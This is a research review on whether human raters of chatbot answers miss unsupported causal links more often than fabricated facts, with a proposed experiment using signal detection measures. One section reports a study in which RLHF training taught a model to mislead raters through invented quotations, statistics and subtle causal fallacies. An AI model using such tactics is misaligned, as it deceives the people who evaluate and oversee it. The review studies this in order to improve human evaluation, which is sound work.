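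Readers' knowledge of the subject also mattered. Advanced doctoral students in economics and in other fields read texts in which, for example, exports fell because inflation weakened the country's competitive position. Both groups knew the concepts equally well, but only the economics students were familiar with the relations between them. The economics students took longer to read the explanation when the text left out the relation (3,449 milliseconds) than when it stated it (3,027 milliseconds), while the other students' times hardly changed.

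Noordman and colleagues also conclude that readers infer the general rule behind a familiar causal link only if the text has a connective such as "because". When a sentence about a driver delayed by a traffic jam included "because", people read the end of it more slowly and later confirmed more quickly that traffic jams cause delays. This seems to conflict with Singer's result for the bonfire pairs, which had no connective. But the bonfire study compared a causal pair with a merely temporal one, while the traffic study compared the same causal events with and without "because". Both results could be right if readers consult their knowledge whenever events look causally related, and do so more thoroughly when there is a connective.

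### Why a plausible link passes

In Singer's model of validation, readers compare a link with their general knowledge, not with a source. The link in the library answer depends on the idea that longer hours bring in visitors. Most people would agree with that, so even a careful reader who follows every step of the model would accept the link, although the source does not support it.

Readers should most easily catch links that clash with something they know well, such as a claim that visits rose because the library closed on Saturdays. If a link is unfamiliar, they may never work out what it assumes. Specialists would check more links, but their knowledge could also make an unsupported link look more reasonable. A librarian who has seen longer hours succeed elsewhere might accept an unsupported claim that longer hours raised visits more readily than other readers would.

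The same reasoning applies to fabrications. An invented visitor survey is also plausible, and a reader without the source has no better way to detect it. There is therefore little psychological reason to expect a difference between links and fabrications when raters judge an answer from general knowledge alone. A difference is more likely when raters have the source, because a rater who looks for the survey finds nothing, while one who looks for the library link finds both of the facts it connects and may supply the connection again.

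That reasoning leads to several predictions about people who rate chatbot answers, some of which bear on experiments already done with raters:

- With the source in front of them, raters will miss plausible unsupported links more often than equally plausible fabrications. Without it, the gap will shrink or disappear.
- Raters who read the source and then work from memory will accept more unsupported links than raters who can look back at it.
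- Raters will miss more links that the wording takes for granted ("the success of the longer hours") than links it asserts.
- Specialists will catch more links that are wrong in general, but will have little or no advantage with links that are plausible and merely lack support.
- Asking "Does the source say why visits rose?" will help more than a general request to look for errors.

All of these are extrapolations. Most of the experiments measured fractions of a second as people read a few invented sentences, with no instruction to find errors and no separate source to consult. Raters of chatbot answers usually have more time and know that something may be wrong. The spray-can results suggest that telling people to look for errors reduces misses, but those texts contained a contradiction to find. An unsupported link may contradict nothing, in which case the rater has to notice that a reason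 is missing.

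## Whether human raters miss bridging claims more often than fabrications

The reading experiments suggest that people will miss some unsupported links, but they don't suggest that people will miss them more often than invented facts. No published study seems to compare the two detection rates directly. Several experiments on people judging AI output are relevant, but their results are mixed.

### The hypothesis

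The hypothesis is that raters given the same evidence and time flag a smaller share of unsupported bridging claims than of fabrications. For a fair test, the two kinds of error must be equally plausible, and raters must wrongly flag sound bridging claims as often as sound factual claims.

In one faulty version of the library answer, the library extended its hours "and, as a result, visits rose 18%". In another, the library extended its hours, "a survey found residents delighted", and visits rose 18%. The source doesn't give a reason for the rise or mention a survey. If the hypothesis is right, fewer raters will object to "as a result" than to the survey. A rater who objects only to the 18% figure has not detected either error.

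False alarms matter because a suspicious rater can flag unsupported links without being able to tell them from sound ones. Suppose raters flag 60% of unsupported links and 50% of fabrications, so links seem easier to catch. If they also flag 50% of sound links but only 5% of genuine details, they are mostly flagging links regardless of support, and they are much better at recognising fabrications.

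Someone who manages raters may care more about whether raters miss a larger share of the unsupported bridging claims that chatbots actually write than of the fabrications. This could be true even if the hypothesis is false, because chatbots' bridging claims may be more plausible than their fabrications. Testing it would require natural errors rather than errors matched for plausibility, but such a test would not show whether the kind of error or its plausibility made the difference.

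### Wrong relations and missing support

One experiment compared how often people catch wrong relations and invented things, but it used pictures. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, by Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), 27 people saw a picture for six seconds, then read a model-written sentence about it one word at a time and judged whether the two matched. They caught 89.3% of the sentences that mentioned something not in the picture, 86.2% of those with a wrong detail such as a count, and 90.9% of those with a wrong relation. The differences were not statistically significant.

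Half of the 120 sentences were accurate, and overall accuracy was 84.3%, which implies that people also rejected about a fifth of the accurate sentences. Only 13 sentences had a wrong relation, which may be too few to detect a modest difference. Still, if people were generally bad at checking relations, they should have caught noticeably fewer relation errors than invented objects.

This is hard to apply to the library answer because a picture shows how the things in it relate, while the library source does not show what caused the rise in visits. A rater has to notice that this evidence is missing, which may be harder than noticing evidence that contradicts the claim.

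*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata et al., 2026) provides some evidence on this question. Twelve people answered quiz questions about documents describing fictional companies, using answers GPT-5 had written. The researchers had altered many of these answers by adding one statement that contradicted the documents, one that the documents neither confirmed nor refuted, or both. Participants had five minutes per answer and could open the documents by pressing a button.

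Without highlighting, participants correctly answered 70.1% of questions about contradicted statements, 72.1% of those about unsupported statements, and 89.9% of those about sound content. The similar accuracy on contradicted and unsupported statements weakens one argument for the hypothesis, which is that raters miss unsupported links because those links contradict nothing.

The quiz result weakens that argument only a little. The researchers did not test the difference between the two kinds of error statistically, and quiz accuracy doesn't measure how often participants noticed errors. A participant could find the right answer in the documents without noticing the chatbot's mistake, or could guess it. The category of unsupported statements also mixes links with fabrications. In one published example, the chatbot's answer is that a company will phase out a type of network connection "in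 response to" a revision of its security audit standards. Neither the revision nor the phase-out appears in the documents, so the sentence contains two fabrications joined by a causal link. Anyone who noticed either fabrication would not need to consider the link.

Without highlighting, participants opened the source documents an average of 9.3 times per 20 answers, so they dealt with more than half of the answers without looking at the source. The earlier prediction that raters with the source will miss more links than fabrications assumes that they look at it.

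Highlighting suspect sentences, with different colours for contradicted and unsupported statements, raised accuracy to 85.0% and 81.2%. But the highlights came from an automatic detector that rarely made mistakes on these planted errors. In a follow-up, Kamei and colleagues deliberately put wrong highlights on 10 of 20 answers, and accuracy was 78.6% on those and 90.0% on the rest. The two sets contained different questions, so the wrong highlights may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the result is a reason to worry that a detector that finds fabrications but overlooks unsupported links could lead raters to trust an unmarked "as a result".

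### Plausibility and warnings

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 419 participants recruited online, but the experiment compared fabrications with other fabrications. Participants rated the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers to general questions from 1 to 5. Each question had a genuine answer, a subtly false one and a blatantly false one. For example, one question was what colour the Sun is when viewed from space. The genuine answer was white, and the subtly false one was "a pale violet hue". The blatantly false one was neon green, and it cited "recent revelations" about a secret that space agencies had guarded. About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer.

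| Answer | Mean rating, no warning | Mean rating, warning | Detected, no warning | Detected, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | | |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

Without a warning, people detected blatant falsehoods 23 percentage points more often than subtle ones. An experiment that compared plausible links with outlandish fabrications could therefore find a similar gap even if links were no harder to catch than equally plausible fabrications. Any everyday impression that people notice invented facts but overlook bad reasoning could arise the same way, since the invented facts people remember noticing are probably the outlandish ones.

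The warning made people more sceptical of both kinds of falsehood but had no significant effect on their ratings of genuine answers, so it seems to have improved their judgment rather than making them suspicious of everything. However, its wording covered possible inaccuracies "about people, places, or facts", which are mostly the things that models fabricate. A warning about unsupported reasoning might work better for unsupported links, but Nahar and colleagues did not test one.

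The violet Sun example also shows how hard it is to plant a fabrication without also planting a bridging claim. The false answer attributes the colour to "the absence of Earth's atmosphere", which is a real feature of space and which the genuine answer uses to explain why the Sun looks white. Attaching this familiar explanation to an invented colour may have helped the fabrication go unnoticed.

### Assertive wording

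How confidently a model writes also affects whether people catch its errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to look for specific types of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by several models. Hidden instructions made some outputs cautious and others authoritative. The researchers checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of outputs marked with each error, first by crowd workers and then by the researchers, excluding outputs in which the model refused the request.

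| Style | Factual error | Misrepresents the request | Contradicts itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% / 12.5% | 8.5% / 14.6% | 2.7% / 2.1% |
| Normal | 4.3% / 20.3% | 5.0% / 15.2% | 0.2% / 1.7% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% / 24.6% | 2.6% / 19.3% | 0.3% / 1.8% |

Crowd workers reported factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate when the writing was cautious, but at less than a tenth of that rate when it was authoritative. The crowd workers may have flagged different outputs from the researchers, so these ratios are not detection rates. The researchers' figures also come from at most about 60 outputs per style. Still, the pattern is strong, and it goes in the same direction for misrepresentations of the request.

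"As a result" is an assertive phrase because it leaves no room for another cause. An invented statistic is usually just as assertive, though, so assertiveness should make raters more likely to miss both kinds of error. It would make them miss bridging claims more often than fabrications only if models hedged their fabrications more than their inferences, which Hosking and colleagues did not examine.

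Comparing the columns is more useful. Workers could check for misrepresentation by rereading the request on the screen, while for factual errors they were instructed to use Wikipedia or Google. In the normal style, crowd workers reported misrepresentations at 33% of the researchers' rate and factual errors at 21%. The gap was smaller in the authoritative style and absent in the cautious one. This modestly supports the view that people mostly miss the errors they would have to look up, which would include many fabrications. Self-contradiction, which readers can detect by thinking alone, was too rare to compare.

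Hosking and colleagues also found that workers did not judge each type of error separately. As an attention check, the researchers included some outputs that answered a different request. This made the outputs irrelevant but no less factual, yet workers also marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction. A bad overall impression apparently made them see other faults. Conversely, the good impression made by an otherwise accurate explanation could lead raters to miss its one unsupported bridging claim, though it could equally lead them to miss one invented figure.

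### Training a model on human approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for output that people would approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to catch. A small Llama model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens it was too long to read carefully in that time.

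The training barely improved the model's accuracy, but it made its mistakes more convincing. When the reward imitated human judgments on this task, raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. When the reward was based on general preferences between chatbot answers, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a separate programming test, where raters had ten minutes per program, acceptance of faulty programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Raters of the passage questions used their full three minutes before and after the training, so laziness doesn't explain the change.

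Wen and colleagues mention "subtle causal fallacies" among the trained model's tactics, along with invented evidence, selective quotation and arguments that were consistent but wrong. They identified these tactics by reading examples and raters' comments. They did not count how many wrong answers contained a causal fallacy or how often raters missed one, so the list doesn't establish that raters tend to miss bad links.

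The study's examples suggest that training made both bridging claims and fabrications more persuasive. Before training, the model's causal fallacies were often obvious and raters frequently recognised them, while its invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Fabrication was the more dangerous error in a question about open-access journals, which are free to read. The untrained model defended the wrong answer, that publishers would gain funds, by arguing that publishers who stop charging readers can spend the subscription money they would have made, even though they never receive it. The trained model defended the same answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater agreed, citing the statistics.

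### Experts and students at work

Three studies tested people on tasks closer to their own work. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 physicians reviewed 18 AI-written drafts, four of which contained errors. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. This rate is for whole drafts, so it can't show whether the physicians were worse at catching bridging claims or fabrications.

Raters may also notice an error and still send the draft unchanged. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI judge's output on teaching videos and had experts check it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. Counting only revisions would have suggested that the experts noticed almost nothing. Researchers comparing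 bridging claims with fabrications should therefore ask raters what they noticed, especially since a rater may correct an invented number but leave a doubtful "because" unchanged.

The third study comes closest to testing whether people notice bad inference. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, gave 30 engineering students a ChatGPT o1 solution with three errors and asked them to find the errors. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%.

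The problem was to choose two electrical components and a switching rule that would keep a circuit's unwanted "reactive" power small as the load varied. The o1 model's solution was based on the wrong assumption that this power should be cancelled completely at the two ends of the load's range. The best solution cancels it at two points inside the range, which halves the worst case from 48 to 24 units. Most of o1's arithmetic after that assumption was correct, but its conclusion that "one cannot do better" did not follow. The third error was a wrong range of numbers, so two of the three were failures of reasoning. The paper does not report how many students found each error.

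In 2023, Talkington and Molzahn set a similar task using a GPT-4 solution with nearly a dozen errors, including wrong formulas and a value that was off by a factor of a thousand. Of the 28 students, 21 found all or nearly all of the errors. Better models may therefore make fewer but subtler errors. The comparison is loose because the students and the problems were different. The o1 model is also now old, and its successor, o3, solved both problems essentially correctly.

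One student's experience illustrates how a rater can miss a bad inference. The student worked through the 2025 problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and did not know how to proceed. A rater and a model can easily make the same tempting inference, but they are unlikely to fabricate the same survey independently. A second rater would not help much if that person also found the inference tempting.

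### When raters answer a different question

A rater may also miss an unsupported link by misunderstanding the task. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics on the research team scored answers from four chatbots over three rounds. In the first round, each score had its own criterion and question, but the evaluators' written explanations showed that they had merged the criteria. When asked about entailment, they had sometimes judged whether the answer was correct or went into enough depth.

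If raters judge whether a claim is correct when asked whether the evidence entails it, the mistake would affect bridging claims more than fabrications. They will pass a bridging claim that is probably true, even if nothing supports it. An invented survey is false however plausible it sounds, so raters who check it can still catch it.

One case from the third round resembles an unsupported bridging claim. The researchers asked Gemini what had changed in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said the charter did not exist, but then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field as though they answered the question. None of the three evaluators objected. Oliveira and colleagues also found that evaluators gave credit for length and for the number of references, and they suggest that people become less likely to verify details or causal links once an answer feels useful.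 But they report no detection rates, and three evaluators are too few to represent raters in general.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) comes closest to asserting that people miss bridging claims more often than fabrications. Students most often reported problems with citations and invented information, and the paper concludes that flawed reasoning goes unnoticed because it takes expertise to detect. The conclusion may be right, but self-reports can't establish it, because students would report few reasoning errors whether they missed them or the errors were rare.

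### The case for missing fabrications more often

There is a good argument that raters miss fabrications more often than bridging claims. Raters have to search to find out that visits rose 8% and not 18%, or that a survey never took place, and many raters don't search. But they can spot an unsupported inference just by reading the answer. In the library example, a reader can see without opening any documents that the answer gives no evidence that the longer hours caused the rise.

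The study of ten scientists described earlier supports this argument. All ten noticed a chatbot's misinterpretations of their papers unprompted, but only one noticed its invented citation details. A misinterpretation is not the same as an unsupported link, and scientists know their own papers unusually well, but the difference within this one group is large and runs against the hypothesis. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, who received no sources, also relied on reasoning. When asked afterwards why they had judged answers to be false, 58% mentioned logical errors and 57.5% a lack of common sense. Even more, 70.6%, mentioned claims they could not verify. These reasons are self-reported, and some participants may have seen logical errors where there were none.

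The disagreement is about what a reader can learn just by thinking. The argument is clearly right about links that are obviously absurd, such as the earlier one between Tokyo's population and the height of Mount Fuji. A reader can reject that "because" without a source, but would need one to check the population figure.

Thinking about the answer works much less well for plausible links. In the library answer, something else could have caused the rise, but the same is true of almost every causal claim, including well-supported ones. If the source had included the survey showing that all the extra visits fell in the new evening hours, the chatbot's sentence would read the same, and a reader without the source would have the same doubts. Someone who flags the link because of those doubts will flag sound links just as often. That raises the detection rate and the false alarm rate together, so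 the hypothesis has to hold false alarms equal.

Without the source, raters can spot absurd links, but they cannot tell whether a plausible link is supported or a plausible claim is fabricated. The opposing argument therefore shows that fabrications are harder to catch than absurd links, but not that they are harder to catch than plausible links. How much this matters depends on how many absurd links chatbots still write. The examples from Wen and colleagues and from Talkington and Molzahn suggest that training and better models make bad reasoning less obvious, but these studies did not measure how common absurd links are.

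### Which conditions favour each outcome

The evidence is too indirect for a single answer, but it supports some expectations about particular situations.

| Situation | What raters probably miss more often | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They have the source and look up each name and number | Links | They find no trace of the fabrication but find both ends of the link |
| They have the source but little time | Unclear | They may check neither, so plausibility and tone decide |
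| They have no source, and the link is absurd | Fabrications | They can reject the link by thinking |
| They have no source, and both errors are plausible | Neither | Nothing on the page gives either error away |
| They would have drawn the same inference themselves | Links | Their own reasoning seems to confirm the answer |
| They must say where the source states each link | Fabrications, or neither | The question directs them to the missing support |

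The first situation matters most for evaluation, because most of the annotation projects described earlier gave people the source and asked them to compare it with the answer. In that situation, people probably do miss bridging claims more often than fabrications, at least when most people would find the link natural. No experiment has measured the gap, which could be a few percentage points or thirty, so this conclusion is based mainly on the reading experiments and on reasoning about what people find when they search the source.

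The evidence gives no good reason to think that bridging claims are a greater danger than fabrications to members of the public who read a chatbot's answer without checking it. These readers often miss plausible fabrications. In a study by Nahar and colleagues, participants failed to detect about three quarters of the subtle fabrications, even though they knew their task was to judge accuracy.

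## Designing a direct comparison of the two detection rates

Researchers could compare the two detection rates directly by planting unsupported links and equally plausible fabrications in otherwise accurate answers and recording which ones raters miss. Nobody has tested this proposed design.

### Three versions of each answer

The researchers would collect accurate answers about documents describing fictional organisations, so that raters could not rely on what they already knew. They would then make three versions of each answer. For the library example, suppose the source also records that a council grant made the longer hours possible and that visits across the county rose 6%. Every version would begin "A council grant let the library extend its hours in January 2023, and a bus stop opened outside in February. Visits rose 18% that year", and only the last seven words would differ.

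| Version | Ending |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | "compared with 6% in the county overall" |
| Unsupported link | "because the longer hours drew more people" |
| Fabrication | "and a survey found most residents delighted" |

All three versions mention the bus stop, because an answer that mentioned only the longer hours before the rise would already imply that the hours caused it.

The unchanged version measures false alarms. It contains a sound link (the grant made the longer hours possible) and a sound detail (the county figure), and flagging either would be a mistake. In other answers the sound link would come last, so that position would not favour either links or details.

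The endings match in length and position. Matching them for plausibility and consequence would require a pilot in which people who have not seen the source rate how likely each planted claim seems and how much it would affect the council's decision on evening staff. The pilot is essential because Nahar and colleagues found that people catch blatant fabrications far more often than subtle ones. Style can also reveal an error. For *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), an experiment on tools for checking AI answers, one of the researchers edited the wrong answers to match the right ones in format and level of detail.

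The comparison must count only invented facts as fabrications. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found that 47 of 53 unsupported numbers existed in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or statistic. Such an error connects a real number to the wrong subject, so counting it as a fabrication would make the comparison less clear.

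### Planting and checking the errors

Two recent datasets show how to plant errors on a large scale, though neither has a separate category for unsupported links.

*SciHallu* (Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori, 2025) used paragraphs from research papers published between 2018 and 2021, before AI-written text became common. GPT-4o-mini wrote five candidate versions of each paragraph, and the faulty ones had wrong words, wrong sentences or a different theme. The sound paragraphs also received light edits, so editing alone did not mark a paragraph as faulty. A language model screened the results, and three experts then reviewed 3,407 doubtful cases and rejected 129, or about 4%. The final dataset has 62,596 paragraphs.

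The light edits are worth copying, but two other choices would not suit this study. Hossain and colleagues' selection formula favoured faulty versions that differed most from the original, which probably made the errors easier to find. Their experts also saw the original paragraph and an explanation of the change, so they could confirm that the error was there, but not that it would seem plausible to a first-time reader.

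For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) started with highly rated answers from a science forum on Reddit. A model either negated a statement or swapped a term, for example "RNA" for "DNA", and annotators checked whether the result was coherent, false and correctly marked. In one batch of 400, 58% of the negations and 57% of the swaps passed. If links and fabrications passed at similar rates, about a third of answers would yield a usable example of both, so 120 finished sets would require about 360 attempts.

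Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could locate the errors. GPT-4o located 66% of the negations but only 47% of the swapped terms, so the kind of planted error can matter a good deal. About 61% of the smaller models' wrong choices were unrelated to the actual error. Human raters may also reject a faulty answer for an irrelevant reason, so they should mark the words they think the source does not support and briefly explain why. A mark on "because the longer hours drew more people" would not count if the rater only doubted that the hours had changed.

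### Why the detection rate alone misleads

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, combines the two. In the version that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain, each statement gives the rater some degree of doubt, and the rater flags it if the doubt exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average doubt for faulty statements and the average for sound ones, in standard deviations:

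d' = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A rater who cannot tell faulty statements from sound ones has a d' of 0.

Suppose raters detect 70% of fabrications and wrongly flag 20% of sound details. Their d' for fabrications is 0.524 + 0.842, or about 1.37. If they detect 50% of unsupported links and wrongly flag 10% of sound links, their d' for links is 0 + 1.28 = 1.28. The raters are almost as good at recognising bad links as fabrications, and the detection rates differ by 20 percentage points mostly because they are more reluctant to flag links. If they became as willing to flag links as fabrications while their d' for links stayed at 1.28, they would detect about 69% of the bad links and wrongly flag about 21% of the sound ones.

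Instructions might cause that change. Stanislaw and Todorov cite jury research in which different definitions of reasonable doubt altered jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. They also warn against subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate. In the example, subtracting gives 50 points for fabrications and 40 for links, which still exaggerates the difference.

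Hossain and colleagues' tests of language models show how misleading detection rates can be. The table gives three models' results for paragraphs with wrong words, with d' values calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Errors detected | False alarms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen-8B | 95% | 93% | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-14B | 82% | 26% | 1.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 3% | 1.24 |

DeepSeek's model detected the most errors, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Mistral's model missed about three quarters of the errors and was still much better at telling faulty paragraphs from sound ones.

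The formula assumes that doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread for faulty and sound statements. Ratings can test this assumption, unlike yes-or-no judgements, so after marking an answer, raters could see the relevant claim written out and rate from 1 to 6 how sure they are that it has support. The ratings would also show whether raters who overlooked a bad link could recognise it once someone pointed it out.

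Another way to avoid the effect of reluctance is to show a sound and a faulty version side by side and ask which is faulty. But this may not measure the same ability. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was right 67% of the time when it judged answers one at a time. The theory predicts about 73% for pairs from that result, but GPT-4o was right on only 60% of them. Side-by-side judgments would be a useful extra check, but not a replacement for the main task.

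### Access to sources and time limits

The study would divide raters into four groups. Half the raters would have the source beside the answer, and half would have no source. Within each half, only some would have a time limit. Kamei and colleagues put the source behind a button and logged each click, but a click does not show that someone read the document. Displaying the source would at least spare raters the click, which is one reason they might ignore it.

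A pilot study should set the time limit. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) found that people took a median of 6.9 seconds to judge a news headline, and then used a limit of 6 seconds. Among 760 participants, the limit reduced sensitivity to the difference between true and false headlines from 1.44 to 1.17, without a clear effect on the tendency to call headlines false. If time pressure mainly stops raters from searching the source, it should reduce detection of fabrications more than detection of bridging claims, because raters can catch an invented survey by searching for it and finding nothing.

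Each rater should see only one version of any answer, and the researchers should rotate the versions among raters. In an Indian study of Bad News, an online game that teaches people to recognise misinformation, players were better at telling true headlines from false ones after the game. But everyone had seen one set of headlines before it and another set afterwards, so a difference between the sets could explain the improvement. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, ran a similar experiment with 150 people, swapped the sets for about half of them, and found no improvement. In most of the earlier experiments they review, the game had made people more sceptical of all headlines without making them better at telling true from false. Training raters to look for bad links could have the same effect.

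The researchers could estimate sensitivity and reluctance together in one statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between answers, as Sultan and colleagues did. Separate d' estimates for each person are unreliable when people judge only a few items. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, participants recognised 79.2% of false news items but accepted only 47.2% of true ones. These averages imply a d' of 0.74, but the reported value is 0.33. One possible reason is that each person judged only two false items, so an individual's detection rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%.

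### How many judgments the study needs

Suppose raters really detect 60% of fabrications and 45% of links. To have an 80% chance (the "power") of finding this difference in a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, the researchers need n judgments of each kind of error:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55] / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. The formula assumes that all the judgments are independent, but a careful rater tends to do well on every answer. With m judgments per rater and a correlation of r between them, the researchers have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. For ten judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, so they need about 323 judgments of each kind.

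That is enough to compare detection rates, but comparing d' takes more data because the false alarm rates are uncertain too. If raters wrongly flag 15% of both sound links and sound details, the same detection rates give d' values of 1.29 and 0.91. Finding this difference takes about 430 independent judgments of each kind of error and each kind of sound statement, or about 820 after allowing for correlation between judgments by the same rater.

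The study would also need enough answers, because some planted errors are easier to notice than others. If judgments of the same error by different raters also have a correlation of 0.1, comparing d' would require more than 43 answers, however many raters took part. With 120 answers, the study would need about 1,200 judgments of each kind, or 120 raters per group and 480 in all. These figures are probably somewhat high, since each rater judges both kinds of error and the rater's general leniency partly cancels out. A total of 480 is realistic for an online study, as *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had 505 people judge news comments with and without logical fallacies. But the study would need even more raters to test reliably whether the gap between links and fabrications changes with source access or time.

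### What could go wrong

Raters may flag a planted link because it reads unnaturally. To check for this, the researchers could show another group the same answer but add a passage to the source that supports the link, such as a survey of evening visits. If that group flags the link just as often, the wording is probably the problem. The way researchers produce errors can also affect how many a checker catches. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), automatic detectors caught 88% to 97% of the errors in a benchmark of model-written falsehoods, but only 69% to 78% of falsehoods written by people. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) argues that deliberately induced errors inevitably differ from those in real conversations. The study should therefore include some unedited chatbot answers, even though the researchers could not match their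 errors as closely.

The correct label for a link may also be open to dispute. Signs of this would be that expert judges often disagree about links but not about fabrications, and that most raters accept a few of the links and cite the same passage as support. In *Beyond fabrication*, an annotator relabelled 20 claims without seeing the original labels, and only 75% of the labels matched. Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed in about 73% of cases.

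Keeping only the links that every expert flags would create a different bias, because experts can miss links too and the study would lose the hardest ones. It would be better to have the experts first judge the answers without help, then show them each planted link and ask for a passage that supports it. The researchers would remove a link only if an expert found such a passage.

Raters may also learn to expect an error in every answer, because two of the three versions contain one. In Kamei and colleagues' experiment, 63 of the 100 answers had at least one planted error. If each rater saw ten answers in each version plus ten more without errors, half of their 40 answers would have no errors. Raters who grew more suspicious would raise more false alarms late in the session than early on. Raters might also learn that no answer has more than one error and stop reading after their first mark.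 Including a few answers with two errors would show whether they do this.

### Results that would confirm or refute the hypothesis

The main comparison should be between the two detection rates among raters who have the source and no time limit, because the case for the hypothesis is strongest under those conditions. The table shows four possible results, with invented numbers.

| Detected: fabrications / links | False alarms: details / links | d': fabrications / links | Interpretation |
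|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 50% | 10% / 10% | 1.81 / 1.28 | Confirms the hypothesis |
| 70% / 50% | 20% / 10% | 1.37 / 1.28 | Mostly reluctance to flag links |
| 70% / 70% | 10% / 25% | 1.81 / 1.20 | Supports it, despite equal detection rates |
| 70% / 70% | 10% / 10% | 1.81 / 1.81 | Refutes it |

In the third case, raters detect as many bad links as fabrications only because they flag links more readily, whether good or bad. If they were as reluctant to flag links as they are to flag details, they would miss more of the bad links.

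Before collecting data, the researchers should decide the smallest gap that would matter. A reasonable choice is 0.38, the difference in d' in the sample-size example. If the 95% confidence interval for the gap is entirely above zero, it would confirm that raters are worse at recognising bad links than fabrications. An interval entirely below 0.38 would rule out a gap large enough to matter, and one entirely below zero would mean that raters are worse at recognising fabrications. An interval from −0.1 to 0.6 would be inconclusive.

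The group without the source would test the proposed explanation that raters accept a link because they find both of the claims it connects in the source. If the gap were just as large without the source, that explanation would be wrong even though the hypothesis was right. If the main result suggested that raters were reluctant to flag links, the researchers could tell a new group to flag every unsupported connection, however likely it seems. Detections and false alarms on links should then both rise, with little change in d'.

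## Removing, marking or repairing unsupported links

Once a checker has flagged a link, a writer can delete it, look for evidence, weaken it to what the evidence shows, or mark it as the model's own inference. The flag is worth confirming first, because it may be wrong. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where the two agreed, their labels matched 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The sample was not representative of all claims, but automatically repairing every flagged claim could damage many sound ones.

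### The four repairs

The original library answer has 15 words: "The library extended its hours in January 2023 and, as a result, visits rose 18%." The table shows how each repair changes it. The second row assumes that a search finds the survey of evening visits.

| Repair | Repaired answer | Words | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | "The library extended its hours in January 2023. Visits rose 18% that year." | 13 | No explanation, and the order still hints at one |
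| Find evidence | "The library extended its hours in January 2023 and, as a result, visits rose 18%. A library survey found that all the extra visits fell in the new evening hours." | 30 | Time spent on a search that may find nothing |
| Weaken | "The library extended its hours in January 2023, and visits rose 18% that year. The longer hours may have contributed, as may the bus stop that opened outside in February." | 30 | Twice the length, and no verdict on the cause |
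| Mark | "The library extended its hours in January 2023, and visits rose 18% that year. The source does not explain the rise. I infer that the longer hours helped, but a bus stop that opened outside in February is another possible cause." | 41 | The most words, and a label that readers may ignore |

Deleting "as a result" doesn't fully remove the link, because readers can still infer a cause from two adjacent sentences, as they do in "Max fell. John pushed him." Reversing the sentences doesn't help, since readers would then take the longer hours as an explanation of the rise. The writer has to separate the two facts or add that the source gives no reason for the rise.

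Looking for evidence is the only repair that can give the reader new information. But a search for "longer hours increase library visits" will mostly find pages that make the same claim. It is better to look for facts that could distinguish between the possible causes, such as visits by hour or passenger numbers at the bus stop.

A weakened link can still be unsupported. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* rates causal wording on a seven-point scale, whose upper levels run from "associated with" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". The library source doesn't justify even "associated with", because one library's figures for one year can't show that longer hours and more visits tend to go together.

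Readers may also infer causation after the causal wording is removed. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people took "X is associated with Y" to imply that Y causes X. Readers would therefore probably take "the rise in visits is associated with the longer hours" to mean that the longer hours caused the rise. Naming the bus stop seems more useful than choosing a softer verb, because it gives readers a specific reason to doubt the link.

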